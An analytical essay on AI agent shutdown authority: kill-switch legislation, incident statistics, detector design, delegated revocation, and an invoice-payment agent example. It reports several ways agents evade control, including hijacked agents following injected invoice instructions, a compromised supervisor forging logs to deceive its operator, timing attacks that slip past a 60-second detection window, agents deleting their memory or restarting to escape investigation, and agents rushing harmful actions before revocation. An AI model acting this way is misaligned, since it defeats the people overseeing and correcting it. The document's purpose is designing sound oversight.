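The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the state a role. It would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, to order a company to act once a "covered incident" has occurred. The order must be proportionate, and could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. Any of these events outside a test would count as an incident:

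- The system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill would apply to companies that offer others a system built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

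After carrying out an order, the company would have to confirm that it had done so, and the Secretary would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry or an inspection. That is a sensible guard against false reports of a stop. The bill has no comparable safeguard against false orders, because it doesn't specify how a company should check that an order really comes from the Secretary.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Two weeks later, in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House was about to break until after the midterm elections, and ITPro expects it could take months for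 the president to sign any such bill. WLRN also describes the Frontier Act, introduced in July, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before anyone has been hurt, whereas an order under the Kill Switch Act can come only after an incident.

California has gone less far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that asks for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most capable models, with continuing independent checks that the mechanisms work. Financial Express reports that his office named four expert advisers five days later. The state still has to decide, among other things, who would be allowed to use such a mechanism.

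The US government has already caused one large shutdown without any of these laws. According to Perez, it issued an export-control directive in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A payment agent running on Fable 5 would have stopped working too, even with no complaint against it. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block a known way around the safeguards.

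The directive remains unpublished, and its legal basis is unknown. Anthropic disputed the reasons for it but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. There is no suggestion that anyone forged the order, but an impostor would also send a confidential demand with a short deadline, so officials who hold this power should sign their orders too.

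Other countries have given the power to different people. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, without an institution behind it, would work in a real emergency. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures that include suspending the system, and state agencies may also require a suspension. Of the forty laws, standards and company frameworks Perez examined, only seven contain any binding requirement about stopping.

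The operator should hold everyday authority to shut down the payment agent. A fraudulent invoice falls far below the thresholds in the Kill Switch Act, and a shutdown by the developer would cut off thousands of unrelated customers. The company should still plan for outside shutdowns, because they bypass its verifier. If the developer withdraws the model, the agents that use it stop getting answers. If that disables the reviewing agent while the payment agent runs on a different model, payments have to wait until someone can review them.

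### How often nobody had the authority

Perez also tried to measure how often a harmful AI system kept running because nobody had the legal authority to stop it. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop rules for classifying the incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

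In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped it but didn't, so Financial Express's summary of the study is wrong to imply that no stop was available. The other 632 had no usable stop. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them (80% of the 632 and 42% of all the incidents), and technology was missing in the remaining 126.

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, is one of his examples of a legal gap. Researchers documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it. The courts that heard the challenges let its use continue, and no other body stopped it.

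The result reverses for agents. Of the 35 incidents in which an agentic system had no usable stop, legal authority was missing in 5 and the technology in 30. But Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, which account for 23 of the 30. Only six involved software agents, far too few to support a conclusion about systems like the payment agent.

The legal share also depends on how Perez separated legal gaps from technical ones. His rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, on the ground that victims mainly lack a legal remedy, and he concedes that another reader might classify many of those cases as technical. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible, and he has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed,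 he changed five. The broad finding, that many harmful systems kept running because nobody clearly had the right to stop them, probably holds despite these problems, but the exact 80% figure may not.

Supporters of human control could also cite his finding that 209 of the 241 stops that did happen came from companies, agencies, courts or infrastructure providers, and only 32 from a technical cut-off inside the system. But a database of harms is a poor basis for comparing the two, because an automatic cut-off that works within a second may prevent the harm altogether, and then nobody reports an incident. The need for clear authority also doesn't settle whether a person must hold it.

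### Are people too slow?

The 340 cases in which nobody used an available stop are a problem for the human-only position. Perez describes an extreme example from outside AI. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt began to tighten around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button beside him. An employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Everyone there was allowed to press the button, and pressing it took no expertise.

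A defender can reply that the riders failed because stopping the escalator was nobody's job. A permissions list with three names, one of them on call, avoids this. But the riders could see the man, whereas the person in charge of an AI agent may not know that anything is wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The people with authority over the agents didn't know they had to act, and Hugging Face could only shut the agents out.

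Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes a similar objection to CrowdStrike's product. He told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". The need to act in time counts against slow human operators, but a faster trigger wouldn't help either if it stopped the wrong agent.

The delay can be costly. Suppose the payment agent pays one fraudulent invoice every ten seconds, and the head of accounts needs fifteen minutes to wake up, read the alarm and sign an order. By then the agent has paid 90 of them. If she uses a switch like Okta's and forgets to revoke the existing tokens, the payments continue even after she has used it. For a response in near real time, Okta advises setting up monitoring alerts and keeping a written procedure for the administrator to follow. An automated detector could act sooner, but it would make errors of its own.

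The best reply is to slow the agent down. Perez points out that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but regulators can set a speed limit at which the brakes are good enough. Similarly, if the bank releases no more than €5,000 in any fifteen minutes, an operator who reacts within fifteen minutes can't lose more than €5,000. The bank has to enforce the limit, since an agent that controls its own limit could raise it. The limit also means that honest suppliers sometimes wait longer for their money.

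A limit of this kind doesn't help when a single action does the damage, such as deleting the supplier database. For such actions, the operator can require approval beforehand. Under Sharif's draft, agents at the highest trust level need a person's approval before carrying out deletions or large payments. Because the agent waits for the human, a slow reaction only causes a delay.

This only works if the agent actually waits. Software kits for building agents include approval gates, cancellation and timeouts. The names and documentation of these features imply that no restricted action goes through while a run is paused or cancelled, according to *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a preprint that aims to measure and close the gap between what is implied and what the kits enforce. A company that relies on an approval gate should therefore test it with a real pending action.

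Another reply is to change what happens when people do nothing, as OpenAI did with its rule that staff must pause an activity unless they clear the alarm in time. People still make the decision, but hesitation now leads to a pause instead of letting the agent continue.

These measures make human control workable for an agent that pays invoices. They are much less convincing for an agent that defends a network against attacks, because a speed limit would defeat its purpose and an approval would come too late. Perez himself considers existing institutions weak against catastrophes that unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record. If only people may shut down such agents, some necessary shutdowns will be missed.

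### A deceived operator and a second signature

Agents can still influence a shutdown decision after they are taken off the permissions list. The head of accounts rarely inspects a server herself. She reads a summary, which may come from the supervisor agent. If an attacker has taken over the supervisor, it can send her a report with invented log entries showing that the reviewing agent is leaking supplier data. If she believes the report and signs a shutdown order, the order passes every check. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence that a decision to stop depends on.

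The hardware button doesn't prevent this, because she presses it willingly. She needs evidence the agents couldn't have written, such as records from the network equipment or a phone call to the supplier. Gathering it makes her response even slower. It helps if she can suspend the agent first and investigate afterwards, but suspending the reviewing agent is safe only if unreviewed payments are held.

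Requiring a second signature makes it harder to trick people into a false shutdown, but also harder to carry out a genuine one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's story has a 5% chance of fooling any one person, that any one person has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and that these chances are independent. Suppose also that the attacker tries everyone who could sign.

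| Who has to sign | False stop succeeds | Genuine stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two people | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any one of four people | 18.5% | 0.01% |
| Any two of four people | 1.4% | 0.4% |

If two people must both sign, a genuine shutdown command is nearly twice as likely to fail as when one person can sign alone. Letting any two of four people sign makes both false shutdowns and failures of genuine ones less likely than relying on one person, but the company has to train four people and guard four keys, which gives up part of the advantage of having few operators.

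The figures also overstate the benefit of the second signature, because in practice the two people's chances of being fooled are not independent. If both look at the same false dashboard, whatever fools the first will probably fool the second, and the second signature mostly adds delay. It helps more if the deputy has to check a different source, such as the server's own records, while the head of accounts calls the supplier.

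The AEGIS draft contains this conflict and does not resolve it. It advises confirmation from a senior person before a kill, but forbids anyone to queue or defer a kill. The two rules are compatible if the ban on delay, like the draft's 60-second limit for a kill to take effect, applies only after the senior person confirms. But then an agent could run for an hour while the operator waited for a senior person who was on a plane, and the operator would still be complying with the draft.

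In the invoice system, one signature should be enough to suspend the payment agent, since a mistaken suspension usually causes nothing worse than a late payment. Terminating it, or stopping the reviewing agent in any way, should require two people who have looked at different evidence.

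## The case for automated detectors

A hijacked payment agent could pay 90 fraudulent invoices in the fifteen minutes that a person may need to respond to an alarm. A detector that reacts within a second would let one through. The case for giving detectors the authority to shut down an agent is that they would stop it this quickly, and a person would investigate afterwards.

The security company Check Point wants hijacked agents to be stopped immediately and automatically, because people can't keep up with actions at machine speed, according to the Finnish news site ETN. OpenAI's staff still have 30 minutes to clear an alarm, but Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Other industries have long used automatic shutdowns. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security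 and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions.

The comparison with a refinery is imperfect. Strangers can't usually change the pressure that a sensor measures in a tank by sending an email, but they can change the behavior of an agent that reads invoices this way.

### Limits that need no judgement

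The easiest detectors to defend compare a number with a limit, or a name with a list. If the payment agent may pay out €20,000 a day and asks for €20,001, nobody has to decide whether its behaviour looks suspicious. In the opinion piece *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?*, Ewing (2026) argues for fixed rules like these because the usual guardrails estimate probabilities, and prompt injection can get past them.

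*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) proposes several such limits. Its main example is an agent that checks invoices, much like the reviewing agent. It may read an invoice, validate the VAT and flag the invoice for review. The surrounding software must reject any other tool call before it runs, log it, and report it to the agent's superior. The agent's requests to its model may cost no more than €0.10 in total within a set period, and Larsson recommends 60 seconds. Above that amount, the software rejects further requests and suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the case. The agent can't simply ignore the cap, because the software checks the cost before it calls the model.

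A fixed limit can still stop a healthy agent. In Larsson's example, a retiring agent leaves its successor a note that invoice volume at the end of the month is three times what it can handle. If the company set the cost cap on a quiet day, the agent may hit it on the busiest day of the quarter. Software that applies the cap correctly would then stop the agent because the company set the cap too low.

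Other detectors do need judgement. A security specialist told IT Brew that a gateway between agents and their tools could watch for sudden spikes in call rates or unusually large data pulls. Someone has to define "sudden" and "unusually large", and any definition will flag some legitimate work.

### Two warning signs within 60 seconds

Larsson's draft also has a rule for combining weaker signs. Larsson, who works for the Stockholm company Agentflow, published the draft on 5 April 2026 as an individual submission to the IETF, and no working group had adopted it. It was due to expire on 5 October 2026, so it has lapsed unless he has filed a newer version. The draft is useful here as a detailed proposal, but it isn't evidence of what companies do.

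The rule uses five indicators:

1. An incoming request comes close to the maximum size or exceeds it. The limit in the invoice example is 32,768 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.
2. The agent's output doesn't fit its required format.
3. The software detects and logs an attempted prompt injection.
4. The agent uses up more than half its cost cap within the window, which in the example means more than five cents.
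5. The agent calls a tool that isn't on its list.

If two or more anomalies are active within 60 seconds, the software must suspend the agent at once, without waiting for anyone to respond. A company can choose a shorter window. Larsson argues that a coordinated attack may combine several anomalies, each too weak to trigger a stop alone, and do its damage while a person is still considering the first alarm.

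For example, an invoice with hidden instructions arrives at 09:14:00, and the software logs an injection attempt. Twenty seconds later the reviewing agent tries to approve a payment, an action that isn't on its permitted list. The software rejects the call and suspends the agent. If the agent had waited until 09:15:10, the two signs would have been 70 seconds apart and the rule would not have applied. An attacker who knows the length of the window can therefore try to spread the attack out.

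The draft is inconsistent about what happens after a single indicator. The two-indicator rule lets the agent keep running while its superior considers the alarm, but an earlier passage requires suspension after any detected drift from the agent's permitted behaviour, including a forbidden tool call. A developer would have to choose between them, and the first makes more sense because the second would make the two-indicator rule largely redundant.

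After suspending the agent, the software must reject all queued and in-flight requests, log the active indicators with the full session context, and notify the agent's principal. Someone then has to review the session and authorise the agent to resume. The agent may not restart itself, even after a timeout. The log must include an attestation of a human's identity. This matters because Larsson's "principal" can be another agent. The log also partly meets a requirement that Ariel Parnes of Mitiga raised with Cybernews, "proving afterward what it did".

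Some dangerous behaviour will trigger none of the five indicators. Larsson concedes that an agent could develop goals of its own while using only permitted tools and producing correctly formatted output. In the invoice system, a payment agent that pays a convincing fraudulent invoice would also appear to be working normally, since paying invoices is its job.

### Genuine alarms about healthy agents

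If the same program detects an anomaly and suspends the agent, there is no kill command for an attacker to forge. But many companies will buy a detector from one supplier and run their agents on another's platform, so the detector has to send the platform a kill command. In that case, the detector should have its own key and its own entry on the permissions list.

A signature protects an alarm against forgery, redirection and replay, just as it protects an order from the head of accounts. If the permissions list allows the detector only to suspend agents, someone who steals its key can't use it to terminate any. The signed reason can include the rule and measured values that triggered the alarm, so the head of accounts can later compare them with the logs.

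But the signature doesn't show that anything is wrong with the agent. A detector signs automatically whenever its rule matches, so an attacker who can trigger the rule doesn't need the key. In Larsson's scheme, the size of a request and the presence of an injection attempt both depend on what other people send. A very long invoice with a crude hidden instruction could trigger both indicators. Even if the reviewing agent correctly ignored the instruction, the software would still suspend it, because the third indicator counts injection attempts whether or not they succeed.

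The resulting command passes every check but is still a false stop. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already described attacks that exploit false positives in language model safeguards to block legitimate requests.

Requiring a human to authorise a restart doesn't solve this. The head of accounts spends fifteen minutes reviewing the session and restarts the agent, and then the attacker sends another invoice, which takes him less effort than the review takes her.

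A better defence is to require at least one sign from the agent's own behaviour, such as a forbidden tool call, before shutting it down. When the only signs are in the incoming material, the software can set the invoice aside and block its sender while the agent continues with the others. An attacker can still raise model costs, which look like a sign of the agent's behaviour, by sending hundreds of invoices. The stricter rule will also miss some hijackings in which the agent follows the hidden instruction using only permitted tools.

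### Why most alarms can be false

False stops can outnumber correct ones even when no attacker provokes them, because compromised sessions are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and 10 of them (0.1%) are compromised. Its detector stops 95% of compromised sessions and 1% of healthy ones. On average, it will stop 9.5 compromised sessions and 99.9 of the 9,990 healthy ones, so only about 9% of its stops will be correct.

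The general formula is:

share of stops that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Let p be the share of sessions that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. When p is this small, f affects the share of alarms that are correct far more than d does. Even if the detector caught every compromised session, only 9% of its alarms would be correct, but cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

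A detector may be worth having even if only 9% of its stops are correct. With about ten and a half false stops for every correct one, it is worthwhile if a correct stop prevents more than ten and a half times the loss a false one causes, which seems likely for a payment agent. But if a person needs fifteen minutes to review each stop, 109 stops take 27 hours. Reviewers who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten may begin to approve every restart without looking. Check Point warns that users may also try to get around security tools that interrupt their work too readily.

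Requiring a second indicator can greatly reduce false stops. If it has the same error rates as the first and the two err independently, both will fire in 90.25% of compromised sessions (0.95 × 0.95) but in only 0.01% of healthy ones (0.01 × 0.01). The company then gets nine correct stops and one false one, but misses about one compromised session on average instead of half of one.

The gain depends heavily on the indicators being independent. The third and fourth rows of the table show what happens if 10% or 30% of the first indicator's false alarms coincide with a false alarm from the second. For simplicity, the detection rate for compromised sessions stays the same in those rows.

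| What triggers a stop | Correct stops | False stops | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Two independent indicators | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Two indicators, 10% of false alarms shared | 9.0 | 10.0 | 47% |
| Two indicators, 30% of false alarms shared | 9.0 | 30.0 | 23% |
| Two indicators that always fire together | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Any two of five independent indicators | 10.0 | 9.8 | 51% |

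Shared false alarms are likely in practice. A long invoice makes a request larger and costs more to process, so the first and fourth of Larsson's indicators tend to rise together. The health checks in his draft have a similar problem. A supervisor that checks on an agent more than once a second may treat it as failed only after three missed replies in a row. This protects against a single lost message, but one network fault can block all three replies.

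The last row of the table is closest to Larsson's rule, which accepts any two of five indicators. Five indicators form ten pairs, and any of those pairs could appear by coincidence. Even if all five were independent and as good as the one in the example, only about half the stops would be right. Real indicators would probably do worse, since few hijackings would trip all five at such a high rate. A company has to measure these rates on its own agents before it can tell which row applies.

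These figures hold only when false alarms are accidental, because an attacker can choose an invoice that sets off two indicators together.

### Blocking one action instead of the agent

Many of the 2026 warnings about AI kill switches concern how much they shut down. In their November briefing, Feldgoise and colleagues note that a broader intervention, such as disconnecting a data centre rather than one chip, may cause more collateral damage. They suggest identifying the source of an incident and the least disruptive measure that will halt it. They don't argue against acting quickly, and they accept that broad action may be justified, for instance when an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge.

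Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, told ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if it is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". He was talking about shutting down whole models, however, and suspending one payment agent would do much less damage. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive at a technology vendor, argues that stopping everything to halt one agent can do more harm than the incident. Smith would instead revoke the agent's access to the particular system at risk.

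Check Point goes further and would often block only the dangerous action, leaving the agent running. It distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that pursue their own task too eagerly, which it considers far more common. An overeager agent that meets an obstacle might delete files or fetch data from a source it isn't supposed to use. Shutting it down also ends its useful work, such as a half-finished software migration. Check Point would instead compare each planned action with the agent's original task, block the dangerous ones, and offer the agent a safe way to continue.

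In Check Point's experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action. The agents also finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security mechanism. The company ran the tests in a research environment, not on a commercial product, and it has an interest in the result. ETN's report gives no figures, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

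A mistaken block does much less harm than a mistaken stop, but there are more chances to make one. If each of the 10,000 sessions contains 20 actions and the checker wrongly blocks 1% of healthy actions, it will make about 2,000 mistakes. These are tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do its work, but a serious nuisance if a person has to clear each block.

The larger weakness is that a hijacked agent keeps running. It can try again with different wording or another tool, and it learns something about what the checker looks for from every refusal. Check Point itself recommends an immediate stop in this case. But a detector often can't tell at first whether an agent is overeager or hijacked, because a forbidden tool call fits both. A graded response handles this reasonably well. The software blocks and reports the first forbidden call, then suspends the agent if a second,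 different sign appears soon afterwards. Larsson's rule does the same, on the more sensible reading of his draft.

### Automatic suspension, human termination

For the payment agent, the best compromise is to let the detector suspend the agent but not terminate it. The permissions list can enforce this by limiting the detector's key to suspension orders. A person then decides whether to resume or terminate the agent. Okta's current switch has to be started by an administrator, so it loses the speed that makes a detector useful. Automatic termination would make the effects of a provoked alarm much harder to undo.

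In Larsson's draft, suspension is also the faster way to stop an agent. Termination sets off a retirement procedure in which the agent accepts no new tasks but has up to five minutes to finish its current ones, then writes notes for its successor on what it has learned. A hijacked agent could use that time to complete a fraudulent payment and leave misleading notes. Suspension cuts off the agent's requests immediately, so it should come first even when termination is almost certain to follow.

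Under this compromise, a healthy agent that the detector suspends at two in the morning stays idle until someone reviews the session, so the company needs someone on call with the authority to resume the agent. The company also has to hold unreviewed payments while the reviewing agent is suspended.

This arrangement suits an agent whose work can wait, but is less suitable for one that defends a network, because an attacker might trigger an alarm to switch off the defence. In that case, the detector should block individual actions where it can, and suspend the agent only once a trusted replacement is ready.

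## The case for supervisor agents, and for the agent itself

Unlike a detector, a supervisor agent has information about which task it gave another agent and whether anyone still needs the result. Suppose the payment agent creates a sub-agent to pay a few foreign invoices. After the last payment, no detector would stop the sub-agent because its behaviour looks normal, but it still holds authority that an attacker could use. If a company's agents create hundreds of sub-agents a day, the head of accounts can't sign a termination order for each one.

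### Taking back borrowed authority

The foreign-payments agent can pay invoices only because the payment agent lent it part of its authority. If the payment agent takes this authority back, the sub-agent loses only what it was lent. This is the main argument for giving supervisors kill authority.

An agent that lent authority to a sub-agent has a good claim to withdraw it, but needs some other justification for ending the sub-agent's process or removing permissions that came from elsewhere. Similarly, someone who lends a colleague a company card can ask for it back, but can't dismiss the colleague.

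AEGIS's *Delegation and Principal Chains* (2026), another chapter of the draft identity standard, claims that no mainstream specification for access management defines delegation between agents. The available rules therefore come mostly from drafts, and they differ on the source of a supervisor's power.

Larsson's draft ties the power to terminate agents to rank. He borrows four ranks from law and consulting firms. A partner may create and terminate agents. A senior agent may supervise lower ranks, but its rank alone doesn't let it terminate them. An associate carries out tasks, and a supervising agent must review every consequential action an intern takes. The passage on ranks doesn't limit partners to agents they created, so on its own it might let a partner in the legal department terminate the payment agent. A later passage sets a narrower and safer rule, that an agent should retire when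 it receives a termination instruction from a supervising agent with explicit permission to terminate.

The draft also limits what a parent can pass on:

allowed(A, a) ⇒ allowed(P, a)

A supervisor must be allowed to take every action that the agents it creates may take. This stops it from creating a sub-agent with more power than its own. But it also means a supervisor can't create a payment agent unless it has permission to make payments itself. A supervisor that creates every agent in the invoice system needs all their permissions combined, which makes it the most valuable agent to hijack.

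AEGIS instead ties shutdown power to delegated authority. When an agent loses authority, every agent that received some of it, directly or through other agents, must lose that part too. Those agents keep any permissions they obtained independently.

### A three-level chain

Suppose the head of accounts authorises the supervisor agent to pay out €20,000 a day. The supervisor delegates €10,000 of this limit to the payment agent, which delegates €2,000 to the foreign-payments agent. The treasury department separately lets the foreign-payments agent read exchange rates. The table shows what each agent can still do after a revocation under the AEGIS rule.

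| Whose payment authority the company revokes | Supervisor agent | Payment agent | Foreign-payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-payments agent | Can pay | Can pay | Can only read exchange rates |
| Payment agent | Can pay | Can't pay | Can only read exchange rates |
| Supervisor agent | Can't pay | Can't pay | Can only read exchange rates |

The system must also refuse any submitted payment that the gateway (the checkpoint between the agents and the bank) has not yet carried out, but completed payments remain in effect.

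A mistaken revocation near the top of the chain does a lot of damage. AEGIS forbids reinstating a revoked permission, so after a false stop of the supervisor the company has to issue new permissions at all three levels. If the supervisor had lent authority to forty agents, the company would have to replace the permissions of all forty.

Leaving independently granted permissions in place when a supervisor's authority is revoked can also leave the wrong agent running. Suppose the reviewing agent got its authority from the supervisor, but the payment agent got its authority directly from the head of accounts. Revoking the supervisor's authority then disables the reviewing agent but leaves the payment agent able to pay. The company should instead grant the reviewing agent its authority directly and let the payment agent get its authority from the supervisor. Holding payments until they are reviewed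 also protects against mistakes in these permissions.

### Killing the parent and recalling the children

*Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a post from Stanford Law School's legal technology centre CodeX, criticises a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as the end of a single entity, objecting that "killing the parent does not recall the children". By the time someone stops an agent, it may have delegated tasks to other agents, handed out API keys (the passwords programs use with online services) and started several parallel threads of work.

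Cascading revocation deals well with delegated tasks, provided that the agents need the gateway's permission to carry them out.

Revocation is less effective with API keys, because an ordinary key works for anyone who has it. If the payment agent gave the foreign-payments agent a copy of the bank's key, and the bank accepts requests that bypass the gateway, the sub-agent can keep paying until the bank cancels the key. Revocation also doesn't end parallel threads, which lose access to the bank but still run up model costs and can write to memory that other agents read.

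The cascade may be incomplete even for authority that the gateway does check. AEGIS's *Conformance*, which lists the standard's requirements, makes cascading the default but lets a company switch it off for a particular delegation if it records a justification. This could be sensible for a monitoring agent that has to outlive its creator, but it would let the foreign-payments agent keep making payments after its parent had stopped.

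The revocation may not reach every service. The IETF's *Attenuating Agent Tokens*, a working draft from March 2026, describes tokens whose authority can only stay the same or narrow as one agent passes them to the next. The service at the end verifies the whole chain offline, so it can keep working when the issuer is unreachable. But a service that relies on offline checks alone can't detect that a link in the chain has been revoked. It will accept the token until it expires, so the token's lifetime sets the longest possible delay before the revocation takes effect.

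A service also has to check more than the last link in the delegation chain, because the foreign-payments agent's own credential may still look valid after the supervisor loses its authority. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a September draft, covers delegation between organisations and lets a service check every link. Carrying a revocation into another organisation's systems is harder, and AEGIS leaves it to a later version.

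At one invoice every ten seconds, AEGIS's 60-second limit leaves the foreign-payments agent time to make six more payments. AEGIS also warns that an agent that expects a revocation may rush through its most damaging actions first.

Cascading revocation therefore answers the CodeX objection only for authority that services check against current records. The company also has to end the children's processes. The platform should do this from its own record of which agent created which, rather than rely on the parent, because a hijacked parent may not pass on the order. Larsson's draft requires software to log every new agent, compare it with the list of agents its creator may supervise, and quarantine any agent without valid papers. The CodeX post adds controls for isolating agents and reversing their changes, and limits on spending and the rate of actions. These limits reduce the damage children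 can do before anyone finds them.

### A hijacked supervisor with a valid key

An attacker who hijacks the supervisor can sign valid kill commands and may also be able to mislead the agents below it. AEGIS's *RFC-0019* cites a case in which an attacker's instructions passed from a compromised agent to several others, which then broadcast them. Larsson warns that this kind of traffic uses real certificates and looks legitimate.

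If the signature can't reveal the attack, the company has to limit what the supervisor may order. Each limit below also blocks or delays some genuine stops.

| Limit on the supervisor | What an attacker can still do | Genuine stops at risk |
|---|---|---|
| It may stop only its own descendants | Stop the reviewing agent, if the supervisor created it | Stops of hijacked agents in other branches |
| It may suspend but not terminate | Keep the reviewing agent idle until someone resumes it | Terminations, which have to wait for a person |
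| It may not stop agents that review its branch | Stop the payment agent and delay payments | Stops of a hijacked reviewing agent |
| It needs a second approval from another branch | Stop an agent if he also deceives the second approver | Stops that nobody approves in time |

Limiting the supervisor to its own descendants protects the rest of the company, but an attacker can still get a fraudulent invoice paid without leaving the supervisor's branch. Limiting it to suspensions makes the damage easier to repair. But if payments go through without review while the reviewing agent is suspended, the attacker needs to suspend it for only a few seconds.

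The most direct way to prevent this attack is to deny the supervisor authority over its reviewers, but the rule must also cover indirect ways of disabling them. If the reviewing agent's authority comes from the supervisor, the supervisor can withdraw that authority without sending a kill command, or stop itself and let the cascade disable the reviewing agent. This is another reason for the head of accounts to grant the reviewing agent its authority directly. If an attacker hijacks the reviewing agent instead, a detector or a person has to stop it.

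A company could adapt the rule for second approvals in Larsson's draft. Decisions above a set value, €10,000 in his example, need two approvals from different branches of the hierarchy, so a hijacked supervisor can't get the second one from an agent it created. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone higher up rather than counting as approved. This suits payments well, but waiting is dangerous when a stop is urgent. A kill command also has no obvious euro value to compare with the threshold, so the company would have to list the terminations that need two approvals.

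The supervisor should also never be the only one able to stop an agent, because an attacker who controls the supervisor could let a hijacked payment agent keep running. In the invoice system, it's reasonable to let the supervisor suspend the payment agent and terminate short-lived sub-agents when their tasks are done. Only a human should decide to terminate the payment agent, and the supervisor should not be able to suspend or terminate the reviewing agent.

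### Letting an agent stop itself

An agent may be the first to notice that something is wrong with its own work. If the payment agent finds two different bank accounts for the same supplier in its instructions, it should stop rather than guess which one is correct. Larsson's draft requires an agent to start its retirement when it detects that it can't fulfil its mandate or that its internal state is damaged beyond repair.

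An agent needs no authority over anyone else to stop its own work. A ban on stopping would be hard to enforce, because the harness can keep calling a model but can't make it produce useful output. A company that forbids its agents to stop may end up with agents that only appear to be working. It is better to let every agent stop its own work at any time and report why.

Stopping work is different from terminating, because an agent that stops should leave its memory, logs and unfinished tasks intact for someone to examine. Being allowed to stop shouldn't also let an agent erase them, as Ash did when it deleted its own memory for an impostor. If the agent has created others, the harness also needs a rule for what happens to them, or one agent's decision to stop could halt all the agents below it.

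The first difficulty is forgery. If the verifier accepts a termination order signed with the payment agent's own key, a thief with that key can stop the agent from anywhere. Under Larsson's scheme, a retiring agent also signs a note recommending its successor, so the thief could forge a note recommending a malicious agent.

The company can let an agent stop itself without putting the agent's key on the list of keys that may sign kill commands. The running model requests the stop through a tool call, which the harness can already trace to the right run. No signed message has to cross the network, so a stolen agent key can't be used to stop the agent. A malicious invoice might still cause the model to make the call, but a person can reverse that false stop if the harness only suspends the agent.

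An agent might also stop to get out of a difficult task or an investigation. The reviewing agent could stop whenever an invoice is hard to check, or an agent under investigation could shut down and return as a new run with a clean record. To prevent this, the harness should put the unfinished invoice back in the queue, mark it as unreviewed, and link the agent's earlier runs to the new one. An investigation should continue after the agent has stopped. If one agent stops far more often than others doing the same work, someone should find out why.

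### Why an agent can't prove that it has stopped

An agent must still be running to sign the statement "I have terminated," so the statement is at best a promise that the agent is about to terminate.

In Larsson's retirement procedure, the agent notifies its principal, then stops operating and revokes its own certificate. Because the notification comes before the shutdown, it can't confirm that the shutdown happened. The revocation is better evidence because others can check it with the certificate authority, but revoking a certificate doesn't end the agent's process.

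An agent's silence doesn't prove that it has stopped, either. Under the same draft, agents must answer regular health checks, and a supervisor must treat a missing answer as a failure and start either recovery or termination. But a hijacked payment agent could stop answering and keep sending payments. If the supervisor then starts a replacement without ending the old process, two agents may pay the same invoices.

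Confirmation of a shutdown should come from the harness, or better from the platform underneath it, which can observe the process from outside. Once the platform has checked the processes, pending tasks and credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, it can sign a report with the run number and the time. The agent's own message is useful only as a reason to start these checks.

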